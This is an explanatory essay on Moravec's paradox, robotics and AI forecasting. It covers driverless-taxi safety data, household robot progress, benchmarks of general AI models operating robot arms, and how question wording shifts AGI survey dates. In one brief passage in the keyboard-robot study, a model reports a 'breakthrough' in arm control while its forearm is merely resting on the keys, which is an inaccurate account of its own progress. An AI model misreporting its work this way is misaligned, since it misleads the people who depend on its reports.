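The wet, full mug needs nearly five times the force of the dry, empty one, though the two may look the same from the side. The robot has to estimate the force from information about mugs and kitchens, then correct the estimate as it starts to lift. People make the same estimate without noticing, except when a mug they thought was full is empty and comes up too fast.

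Closing the fingers is harder than it sounds, because a finger that arrives much before the thumb pushes the mug over. Once both are touching the mug, the grip has to tighten quickly enough to lift it but stop before crushing it, in case it is really a paper cup. The hand now blocks the camera's view of the points of contact, so the robot needs sensors in its fingertips. A person picking up the mug may notice its warmth but none of these steps.

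Finally, the mug may slip. Suppose the robot is holding the empty mug with a force of 3.5 newtons, barely enough for dry china, when water runs under its fingers. Friction now supports only part of the weight, and the mug accelerates downwards at *g* − 2*μN*/*m* = 9.8 − 4.0 = 5.8 metres per second squared. It slides about 3 centimetres in a tenth of a second and 26 centimetres in three tenths, by which time it has left the hand. To save it, the robot has to detect the slip and more than double its grip within roughly 100 milliseconds. Simon saw nothing of interest below that timescale. People often tighten their grip before they realise that anything has slipped.

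People do all this by tacit knowledge, and much of the work is arithmetic on quantities they never knew they were estimating.

### What could make such tasks hard

Moravec's own explanation was evolution. He thought the sensory and motor parts of the brain contain a billion years of experience of the world, while abstract thought is "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In his view, reasoning isn't very difficult in itself and only seems so because we are bad at it. If he is right, the older an ability is, the harder engineers will find it to copy.

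That prediction fits arithmetic. In 1873 William Shanks finished calculating pi to 707 decimal places by hand, after years of work, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits in a few months. But detecting light is one of the oldest abilities animals have, and a cheap sensor can do it. Language is much newer than grasping, yet machines used it badly until a few years ago. The age of an ability seems to be at best a rough guide to how hard it is for machines, presumably because evolution can spend a long time on something simple.

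If Minsky is right that these tasks seemed easy because the processing is unconscious, people should underestimate any task whose workings they can't observe in themselves, and should become more pessimistic after trying to build a machine that does it. A survey could test this by comparing roboticists' forecasts for household chores with those of other AI researchers. Minsky's explanation doesn't predict which effortless tasks are hard to automate, though, since keeping a steady heartbeat is also unconscious and a pacemaker can do it.

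Moravec also blamed a shortage of computing power. In his essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, on the website Writings by Ray Kurzweil, he estimates that imitating a rat's one-gram brain would take about 50 billion instructions a second, and a human brain almost 100 trillion. Personal computers in 1999 were about a million times too weak to imitate a human brain, and matched only an insect's nervous system. Closing that gap would take about twenty doublings in power. That means 20 years if computers at the same price doubled in power every year, as he said they did in the 1990s, or 30 years at the slower pace of the 1980s.

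This explanation implies that the problem would be solved when computers matched the power of a brain, somewhere between 2019 and 2029, though Moravec thought useful robots would need less. The explanation fits the history of computer vision, which improved sharply once researchers started using fast graphics chips. But the best AI chips passed 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second several years ago. If Moravec's estimate of the brain's power, which he called risky, is anywhere near right, computing power is no longer the main thing robots lack.

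Another possibility is that machines lack training data for these skills. People have published a great deal of text, photographs and recorded speech, but they rarely record how hard their fingers press on an object. If this is the obstacle, machines should learn any skill for which there are plentiful recordings, no matter how easy people find it or how long ago it evolved. Robots should also improve as companies record more movement and touch.

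But babies learn from little data, which is a problem for this explanation. A baby who is awake for 11 hours a day has had only about 4,000 hours of experience by its first birthday. According to *Motor Development* (2015), a handbook chapter, babies can vary their behaviour endlessly to suit the situation, which robots can't, and they learn while their bodies are changing. So a shortage of data matters only because machines need much more of it than babies do. Evolution may explain that difference, if babies are born with much of what robots have to learn.

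Reliability could also be the problem. If a dishwasher holds 30 items, a robot that handles each one safely 99 per cent of the time will drop something in about one load out of four, since its chance of dropping nothing is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. To drop something only about once a year in a house that runs the machine daily, it has to succeed 99.99 per cent of the time. A broken plate is also harder to put right than a bad answer from a chatbot, because the user can usually ask the chatbot again.

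If poor reliability is holding robots back, impressive demonstrations should appear many years before useful products, and the first successful products should do jobs in which mistakes do little harm. Robot vacuum cleaners fit this pattern, since one that bumps into a chair can turn round. However, the calculation assumes that no mistake can be corrected. A robot that could feel a plate slipping and catch it could start with a much less accurate grip. People make similar corrections when their first guesses about weight and friction are imperfect.

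These explanations are compatible. Evolution might explain why babies need so little data, and the lack of data might explain why robots are unreliable. But a forecaster should watch the price of computing under one explanation and the number of hours of recorded data under another.

### Did researchers create the paradox by choosing the tasks?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that there is much to explain. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* he argues that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it mostly describes what AI researchers find worth working on. To test it, someone would have to measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, and plot one against the other.

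He divides tasks into four groups. Many are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses or judging how bright a picture is, and programmers solve these every day without attracting attention. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or share prices and reading undeciphered scripts, and serious researchers mostly avoid them. Tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, such as football, make good research problems. Tasks that are hard for people but easy for machines, such as searching the web, make good products. Researchers mainly discuss these last two groups, so tasks that are hard for people seem to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

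An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose there are 100 tasks in each of the four groups, so that a task's difficulty for people does not predict its difficulty for machines. If researchers discuss all 200 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, but only 10 from each of the other two groups, they will discuss 110 tasks that people find easy. Of these, 100, or 91 per cent, will be hard for machines, compared with 50 per cent of all the tasks that people find easy.

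The history partly supports him. Minsky and Papert's 1972 *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* notes that puzzles, games and theorem-proving had become the traditional settings for AI research, and explains why they preferred blocks and children's stories. Newell says researchers split into two communities between 1955 and 1965. One worked on problem-solving and kept the name AI, while the other worked on recognising characters, speech and images. In 1971 the main international AI conference decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition. So when people talked about what AI was good at, many results in machine perception didn't count as AI.

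Newell also reports that a "myth" grew up around this split, that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate and the abilities people share with animals were very hard. This is essentially Moravec's paradox, and people were apparently repeating it more than twenty years before *Mind Children*. Newell doesn't argue against it in that passage, and as a pioneer of reasoning programs he had reason to dislike the suggestion that his problems were the easy ones. But he does report that the theorem provers of the early 1970s could handle only trivial tasks and that real mathematics seemed as far away as ever, so if he was right, reasoning wasn't easy either.

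Narayanan makes the same point about STRIPS, which Moravec had praised. Symbolic reasoning worked in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete, but failed on real problems that needed common sense. He suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine can learn without the older abilities it depends on. He also suggests that AI may lack a way to check its work in fields such as law, where nobody can quickly and accurately judge millions of arguments for it. Recent successes in mathematics are consistent with this, since a computer can check many mathematical answers.

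However, choosing tasks selectively can't make an easy task hard. Researchers did some work on seeing and handling objects. From 1965 they were writing programs to recognise solid shapes, and by the late 1960s three American laboratories had started major robotics projects. When Moravec published his book, researchers had been trying to give machines a toddler's skills for over twenty years, and had mostly failed.

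Many people had assumed that anything a child can do must be simple. A few clear counterexamples refute that, however they were chosen. Narayanan's objection works against a stronger claim, that in general, the easier a task is for people, the harder it is for machines. Nobody has shown that. A fair test would need a list of tasks compiled for another purpose, such as a catalogue of what workers do in their jobs.

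One reader of the essay replied that the paradox was never meant to cover every task, only to point out the irony that chess is easier for a computer than filling a dishwasher. Another thought that the real contrast is between abstractions and physical reality. The arrangement of pieces on a chessboard fits in 32 bytes, since four bits are enough to record whether a square is empty or which of the twelve kinds of piece it holds, but no file of any practical size could fully describe a flower. That is a good reason to expect trouble with physical tasks, though a robot doesn't need a full description of a mug to pick it up. The contrast is also close to Narayanan's own distinction between closed and open domains.

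A third reader complained that "hard" can mean difficult to learn, slow or merely unpleasant. Football takes years to play well, and searching a library by hand is mostly tedious. This complaint weakens the paradox as much as the objection to it, because without an agreed measure of how hard a task is for people, nobody can draw Narayanan's graph or say exactly what the paradox claims.

### Has the paradox ever predicted anything?

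If the paradox works as a forecasting rule, then when one task takes people much more effort than another, machines should master the harder one first. The table applies this rule to four pairs of tasks. The date for the breakthrough in object recognition comes from Narayanan, and the outcomes for the later tasks come from Alexander's grading of the 2016 survey.

| Takes people more effort | Takes people less effort | The rule was |
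|---|---|---|
| Beat the world chess champion (1997) | Recognise objects in photographs (about 2012–13) | Right |
| Write a simple sorting program (2021) | Fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant (not reached by 2023) | Right |
| Write a simple sorting program (2021) | Recognise objects in photographs (about 2012–13) | Wrong |
| Write a good high-school essay (2023) | Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room (2022) | Wrong |

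These four pairs are enough to show that the paradox has some predictive value. Anyone who had applied it in 2016 would have expected the sorting program to come before the folded laundry, unlike the experts surveyed that year. But the pairs were chosen with hindsight, so they can't establish a success rate, and the last pair is only a year apart.

The rule failed for effortless tasks that people had recorded many examples of. Before the breakthrough in computer vision, people often cited seeing as a standard example of the paradox, and Narayanan points out that they no longer do. Conversation may be becoming another exception. In 2021, Mitchell listed it among the things people do without much thought that are hardest for machines. In 2025, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human in most of their five-minute chats.

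In 2016 the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng proposed a rule that is almost the opposite of Moravec's. He said that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. Mitchell quotes this as an example of vastly underestimating unconscious thought. But Ng's rule has done better than Moravec's for recognising objects and transcribing speech. Ng's rule covers only mental tasks, so it may not apply to catching a slipping mug. It would have failed badly without that restriction.

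A rule based on training would have got all the later cases right. Machines have done well where they had either a huge supply of recorded examples, as with photographs, speech and text, or a quick automatic check, as with chess and much of programming. Folding laundry has offered little of either, because few people record the forces involved and each practice attempt has to be made with real cloth, which takes time. This rule also benefits from hindsight, but it would still be proved wrong if companies collected vast recordings of robots handling objects and the robots didn't improve much.

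Narayanan worries mainly that the paradox gives false comfort, because people who believe robotics is inherently hard tend to assume there is plenty of time to prepare for robots that work. Researchers had largely worked out the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but a reader in 1988 could not have learned from the paradox that machine vision mainly needed faster chips. Nor does the paradox help predict how long robots will take to learn to use their hands.

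## How well do machines drive and do housework today?

Driverless cars now carry paying passengers through American cities, while household robots are only starting to leave the laboratory. Most adults can both drive and do housework, and companies have promised machines that would do each within a few years. Driving has the longer record, so it better shows how such promises turn out.

### The promises for 2020

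In a 2015 talk, Chris Urmson, who then ran Google's self-driving project, said that his oldest son, then 11, could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that he and his team were "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, cites this promise and two forecasts from 2016. Ford announced that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years, and that by 2025 owning a car would "go the way of the DVD".

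Ford and Zimmer were wrong. Urmson came closer than it seems, because his project, renamed Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020. But the service covered only part of the Phoenix area, so a boy living elsewhere still needed a licence. In 2026 you still can't buy a fully self-driving car.

The word "self-driving" caused some of the confusion. On the scale that engineers use, a level 2 car steers and brakes while a driver watches the road. A level 4 car needs no driver but works only in certain places and conditions, and a level 5 car could go anywhere a person could. In 2016 Tesla began selling a package called "Full Self-Driving" for cars whose drivers still had to pay attention, and it added the word "Supervised" only in 2024. The original name was a wishful mnemonic, describing what the software was hoped to do rather than what it did. Somebody who rides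 in such a car for an hour without incident may think it is nearly driverless, but the driver is still needed to catch its mistakes, even if they happen only once a month.

Rare situations were the bigger problem. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of awkward situation, such as a flooded street or a police officer waving cars through a red light, and a car meets each kind once in a million miles. It would then meet one of them about every thousand miles, or roughly once a month for an ordinary driver. But a test fleet covering 20,000 miles a week would take about a year to meet any particular kind. The engineers could have a car that drives well nearly all the time and still not have seen most of the situations it has to handle, and an hour's demonstration would reveal almost nothing about them.

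### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, now runs more than 4,000 driverless taxis in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. It provides over 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). These figures come from the company, but California's regulator publishes its own. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. The cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

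Waymo's competitors are much smaller. They include Amazon's Zoox and Tesla, whose Cybercab came under federal investigation one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

The best independent evidence on safety is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research institute of American car insurers. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* describes Waymo's own comparison, which covers a longer period. Both studies compare Waymo's cars with human drivers per mile driven in the same areas.

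| | Insurance institute | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million (2021–2024) | 271 million (2019 to June 2026) |
| Crashes that people would normally report to the police | 68% fewer | Not given |
| Crashes with an injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious or fatal injury | Not given | 95% fewer |

The two agree closely on injuries, though the institute covered too few miles to confirm Waymo's later figures. Its results varied a lot from place to place. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the cars crashed 76 per cent less often than human drivers in Phoenix and 35 per cent less often in San Francisco, but slightly more often in Austin, where the sample was small. *Rise of the machines*, the institute's paper, reports that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40 per cent less often than people's, although one might expect a cautious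 car that brakes unexpectedly to be hit more often.

Waymo's own figures need more care. The 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes means 55 fewer than the company's model of human drivers predicts, which implies about three crashes instead of about 58. The difference is large, but a few more serious crashes would noticeably change the percentage. The company also raises its estimate of human injury crashes because people don't report all of them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 75 per cent instead of 82. Airbag deployments are harder to dispute, and in an earlier update Waymo (2026) counted 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag went off.

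Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics say comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with everything else on the road, including old cars, mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. The objection is fair if the question is whether the software drives better than a person would in the same car, but it matters less to a passenger or a pedestrian.

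More seriously, the company's comparison leaves out freeways, and crash counts miss mistakes that don't end in a crash. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city. It said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

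The forecasters of 2015 left out rare situations like these. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also lists cars that passed stopped school buses, drove into flooded streets and shut down during a power cut. Waymo had already tried to fix the fault behind the November incidents in June, when it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because its software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. An ordinary driver crashes more often than a Waymo car but would usually know what a row of cones and flashing lights means.

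On city streets without much snow, machines now seem to drive more safely than people. But the companies were several years too early in forecasting that driverless cars would be widespread, and Zimmer's forecast for Lyft still hasn't come true five years after its target date.

### Towels, shirts and socks

In 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a two-armed robot 50 towels that were new to it. It folded all of them, taking about 25 minutes per towel. The robot found the corners by holding each towel up and turning it in front of its cameras, so the method would not have worked on socks, which have no corners.

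Many robot makers now use learning from demonstration instead. A person steers the robot through a short action hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson on why this method suits folding towels and T-shirts. The robot can see whether it has hold of the cloth, it only has to open and close its grip, and an error of one to three centimetres doesn't matter. In 2026 Understanding AI described a robot folding a shirt as "mundane", and clothes folding is one of four jobs that make up a large part of humanoid robots' commercial work. But the 2016 survey asked about folding as fast as a shop assistant, and the robots now folding clothes may still be slower than that.

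In September 2025 Holson published a list of 15 harder tasks, most of them trivial for an eight-year-old. They included making a peanut butter sandwich and hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Three and a half months later the start-up Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had done ten of them, a result Holson called "wild".

The company reports that its researchers recorded 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. It also reports that the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks and succeeded only 52 per cent of the time. At that rate, the robot needs about two attempts per success. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one and does no damage, the robot would take roughly eight to 19 times as long as a person to finish a task.

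Those results came from practising the same tasks, so they don't show how a robot would manage in an unfamiliar house. Physical Intelligence had reported in April 2025 that one of its models could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. But tidying allows more error than folding, and the company was again testing its own product. Two other companies, Generalist and Skild AI, said in the summer of 2026 that their models could learn a new task from a single demonstration. If outsiders confirm this, teaching a robot a new task would take much less effort than the sock did.

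A few companies planned to put robots into homes by the end of 2026. Understanding AI expected these trials to be small, with people controlling some of the robots remotely. One of the companies, 1X, said it would not accept families with young children. In January, Holson published a second list of tasks for robots, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announcement that a robot had done any of them.

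The best-known performances by humanoid robots are poor evidence of how well robots can do housework. In 2026 one ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any person ever has, and others did backflips on Chinese television. Running and dancing are easier to program than handling objects because, as one robotics executive put it, "the floor doesn't do anything". A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently when a robot picks them up. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, said that people, including himself, are "not very good at judging progress in robotics".

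General-purpose AI models can now fold towels too, though no company designed them for it. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Jia and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra controlled real robot arms. The model succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time in seven of eight set-ups, which covered five kinds of task, including towel folding. But the tasks took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. If folding a towel took about as long as the other tasks, Astra was about as slow as the Berkeley robot was sixteen years earlier. Unlike that robot, though, Astra can also write an essay or a program.

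### Forty computer tasks with and without a body

Two studies from late 2026 tested how well such general models can control a robot. Neither study came from a company whose models it tested.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROSWORLD*, tested five models in three setups on the same 40 computer tasks, such as editing a document or changing an application's settings. In the first setup, the model saw the screen and sent clicks and keystrokes directly to the software. In the other two, it had to use a keyboard and mouse through a robot. One robot had a single arm with a rigid probe, and the other had two arms with jointed hands. The robots, desk and keyboard were simulated, but the simulated keys controlled a live computer desktop. With the robots, the model saw the screen and keyboard only through cameras and wasn't told where the keys were. A key registered once the robot had pushed it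 down two millimetres.

With direct control, each model completed between 31 and 39 tasks. The table shows how many they completed through the robot.

| Model | One arm with a probe | Two arms with hands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 28 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0 | 0 |

The models usually chose the right steps. They mostly kept to the plan they had used on screen, but replaced mouse clicks with keyboard shortcuts, which are easier for a robot. Their most common failure was missing the key, which happened on 27 to 32 per cent of attempts for the two GPT models and 40 to 70 per cent for the others. When a model missed with the probe, the tip was usually not touching anything. GLM-5.3-Flash once reported a "breakthrough" in controlling its arm while its forearm was resting on the keyboard and pressing keys.

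Hands helped Astra but made Claude Opus 5.5 much worse, partly because hands gave Claude more ways to hit the wrong key. Of the 304 failed attempts, 239 ended because the model had used up its 100 decisions. A higher limit would probably not have helped much, since Astra completed only two more tasks with each body between its 80th and 100th decisions. Astra needed a median of eight decisions for the tasks it completed on screen and 33 for those it completed through the robot.

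The gap is partly due to Ma and colleagues choosing tasks that leading models already did well on screen. Harder tasks would have lowered the on-screen scores and left less room for a drop. But the test was easier than real housework in one way, because the simulation paused while the models were thinking, whereas a real robot would have to react in time if a plate slipped from its hand. A full run took two to five hours, most of it thinking time. The study also provides little evidence about robots that companies train specially to handle objects, since the five models tested were general ones.

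The first version of the test hardly exists for a person, because nobody can use a computer without pressing something. Even office jobs that people describe as purely mental involve typing.

### Nine models and two real arms

Leet and colleagues used a real robot with two arms, each ending in a simple gripper. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received images from three cameras and chose where each gripper should go, and ordinary software calculated how to bend the joints. The six tasks were stacking bowls, putting objects in a safe, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing bottles upright. Each model, some with several settings, made 20 attempts at each task, with at most 40 actions per attempt.

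The scores gave credit for partial progress. Putting three objects in the safe and closing the lid, for example, earned 25 per cent for each object and 25 per cent for the lid. The best average score was 48.4 per cent, from Gemini 4 Argon, with Claude Opus 5.5 just behind. The robot usually completed part of a task and then ran out of actions or made a mistake it couldn't undo, such as squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach, so this score doesn't mean it completed half of its tasks.

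Results varied greatly between tasks. The five stronger models each stacked the bowls in at least 70 per cent of their attempts, while the four weaker ones each did so in at most 25 per cent. The robot stood a bottle upright in only six of 180 attempts, and never stood up two in the same attempt. The researchers had made that task unusually hard by placing the bottles near the limit of the robot's reach.

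Speed and cost also varied. In this table, a stage is one scored part of a task, such as getting one object into the safe.

| Model | Average score | Minutes per stage | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48.4% | 8.5 | $0.97 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high reasoning) | 42.5% | 1.9 | $1.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high reasoning) | 38.2% | 1.7 | $1.22 |

Argon thought for so long between movements that an arm sometimes overheated from holding itself up, which ended the attempt. A person could put an object in a safe in a few seconds.

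Leet and colleagues report that among models that set a new record between July and October 2026, the average score doubled about every 54 days. Their paper's title refers to Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods using more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. They suggest that general models may come to rival robots designed for specific work.

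Three months of results can't support a long forecast. At that rate, the score would double from 48.4 per cent to nearly 97 per cent in under two months, and it couldn't double again because the maximum is 100 per cent. The models would also still have to become faster and more reliable. Another reason for caution is that GPT-6 Astra graded all the attempts from video, including its own, although it didn't give itself the top score.

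A system that does well in simulation can fail on a real robot. Zhang and colleagues, a third team whose results Leet and colleagues also summarise, found that Astra beat all 40 published entries from robot-control systems on a set of 42 simulated tasks. They then tried it on real robot arms, but stopped after 33 recorded attempts because it kept commanding unsafe movements that damaged the hardware.

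### The argument about touch

Brooks thinks present methods won't give humanoid robots skilful hands. In autumn 2025 he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over people's manual work within decades. He has unusual experience of the problem, having led the Cog project and later sold thousands of robots to factories. He also has a commercial interest, because his present company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why he isn't building humanoids.

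His argument starts with machine learning's successes in recognising speech, labelling pictures and producing language. In all three, he says, engineers already had ways to record the right information and prepare it for learning. Telephone engineers had found out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech. Digital pictures keep neighbouring points of a scene together, and writing had recorded language as text. Nobody has developed anything similar for touch, so nobody can record everything a hand feels and play it back to someone else.

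A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Tesla and another humanoid maker, Figure, were training their robots on videos of people's hands, which don't record what the hands feel. Brooks concludes that they are collecting the wrong data, however much they collect. He expects it will be more than ten years before anyone profits from humanoids with even minimal dexterity.

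As evidence, he describes a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic, she fumbles, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

The film shows that touch is very useful, but she does light the match in the end. She could still see it and feel the forces in the rest of her hand, and she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips. A robot without touch might also be slow and clumsy but still able to do the task. The bowl-stacking results fit this. The bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it had caught one or closed on nothing. The stronger models checked by trying to lift the bowl and looking at the result, while the weaker ones often let go of bowls they were already holding.

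Events since Brooks wrote also count somewhat against him. He had pointed to Holson's 15 tasks as examples of what humanoid robots would need to do, and within four months one company's robots had done ten of them, though they succeeded only about half the time. But progress on folding laundry doesn't refute what Brooks said about matches, because Holson had explained that folding towels and T-shirts needs little sense of touch.

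Understanding AI quotes the roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins as saying that there has been "a real breakthrough" in teaching robots to handle objects, and that the field now feels the way self-driving cars did in 2015. A small public self-driving service opened five years after Urmson's promise, and about six more years passed before Waymo reached 15 cities. Household robots could take longer because homes vary more than roads, or less time because a dropped plate is less dangerous than a crash. Understanding AI itself estimates that useful humanoids are many years, perhaps decades, away.

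Lighting a match would be a good test of Brooks's argument. If a robot trained only on video could reliably take a match from an unfamiliar box and light it in 28 seconds, it would equal the woman with numb fingertips. To equal her normal time of seven seconds, it would have to make up for lacking all the information she normally got through her fingertips.

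## Is the missing definition the cause, or is something else?

No test for human-level AI is accepted by everyone, whereas it is easy to check whether a robot has lit a match in 28 seconds. If that is why the forecasts go wrong, the dates people give should depend heavily on how the goal is worded, and forecasts of exactly defined goals should be more accurate.

### Every task and every occupation

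The best evidence on wording comes from an experiment within a survey of 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) described human-level AI in two ways and gave each description to a different random group.

One group, of 1,714 people, forecast when there would be high-level machine intelligence, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, of 774, forecast full automation of labour, meaning that whatever the occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better than people and at a lower cost. Both groups were told to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The first group's combined forecast gave an even chance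 of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, while the second group's put an even chance of full automation at 2116.

The forecasts put the harder goal earlier, which is the wrong order. An occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation of labour could come first, since some tasks belong to no occupation, but it shouldn't come 69 years later. Nobody contradicted themselves, because different people answered each question, but the two groups can't both be right.

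The same thing happened in other years. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest round of the survey, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026. About 10 per cent of the people invited replied, and 1,580 of the replies were counted.

| Survey | Even chance of every task | Even chance of every occupation | Gap | Second wait divided by first |
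|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap has nearly halved because both waits have shrunk together, and the wait for occupations is still about four times the wait for tasks. The smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that researchers are sorting out the confusion.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People answered the question about occupations after answering others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after naming a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them notice work they would otherwise have overlooked.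 If so, people asked about "tasks" overlook part of the hidden work, *H*, and they overlook less of it after considering a list of jobs.

Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The jobs they named count somewhat against this, since the most common were in computing and mathematics (91) and in the sciences (77). The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that respondents expected people to bar machines from at least one job. That would explain the late date only if respondents ignored the instruction to think about feasibility.

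Besides wording, the dates depend on whether people are asked for years or probabilities. As in 2016, half of each group gave years and the other half gave probabilities. Given an identical definition of high-level machine intelligence, those who gave years expected a wait of 17 years, while those who gave probabilities expected 34.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers from 2023. Among people who gave years, the median wait was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Among people who gave chances, the median chance within 20 years was 30 per cent for tasks and 2 per cent for occupations. For 2080 and 2100, the chances people gave for occupations clustered near zero and near certainty, so they still disagreed despite having a written definition.

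Adamczewski thinks the two questions should count as one, which gives an even chance by 2073, a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. He is only moderately confident about this, and it means averaging the answers of people who may have had different things in mind. But he has a good reason for wanting a single answer, because he found that the date for tasks, 2047, had received far more coverage than the date for occupations, 2116. Someone who followed the news would probably have read only about the first.

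### Current forecasts and their definitions

Other forecasters use other definitions. Metaculus has two questions about general AI. The easier one requires a single system that can pass a typed Turing test, do well on school mathematics and language puzzles, and learn an old video game quickly. The harder one requires a longer and tougher Turing test, high scores on tests of knowledge and programming, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from its instructions.

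The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May of that year. The institute has a demanding definition of AGI, which requires an AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel included superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

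| Forecasters | What has to exist | Median or even-chance date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | A system that passes the easier set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | A system that passes the harder set, including the model car | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
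| AI experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines that could do every occupation | 2098 |

The panel's median date of 2050 applies only "if before 2100", and its median chance of AGI arriving by 2100 was 80 per cent. Half of that is 40 per cent, so the panel saw roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and its date for an even chance would be later. The question also depends on whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so even this careful definition relies on people recognising it.

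Definitions alone can't explain all the differences in the table, because different people answered at different times. The institute's panel gave a later date than the researchers, even though its definition leaves out physical work, which the researchers' "every task" includes. The two Metaculus questions are easier to compare, since both went to users of the same site. The harder tests add only about four years to the forecast, which is reasonable for a harder question and much less than the gap between tasks and occupations. Metaculus users can read both sets of tests side by side, which probably helps them keep their dates consistent.

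Comparing headline dates over time can mislead for the same reason. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports polls from 2012 and 2013 that gave a median date of 2040 to 2050, with a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Those polls asked only for a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical person. The December 2024 survey set a much harder standard and gave 2042, so researchers now expect more by about the same date.

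Giving researchers the same definition of AGI doesn't settle whether it exists either. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers that October. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. In this small sample, 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed by that definition, another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 3.9 per cent thought it impossible.

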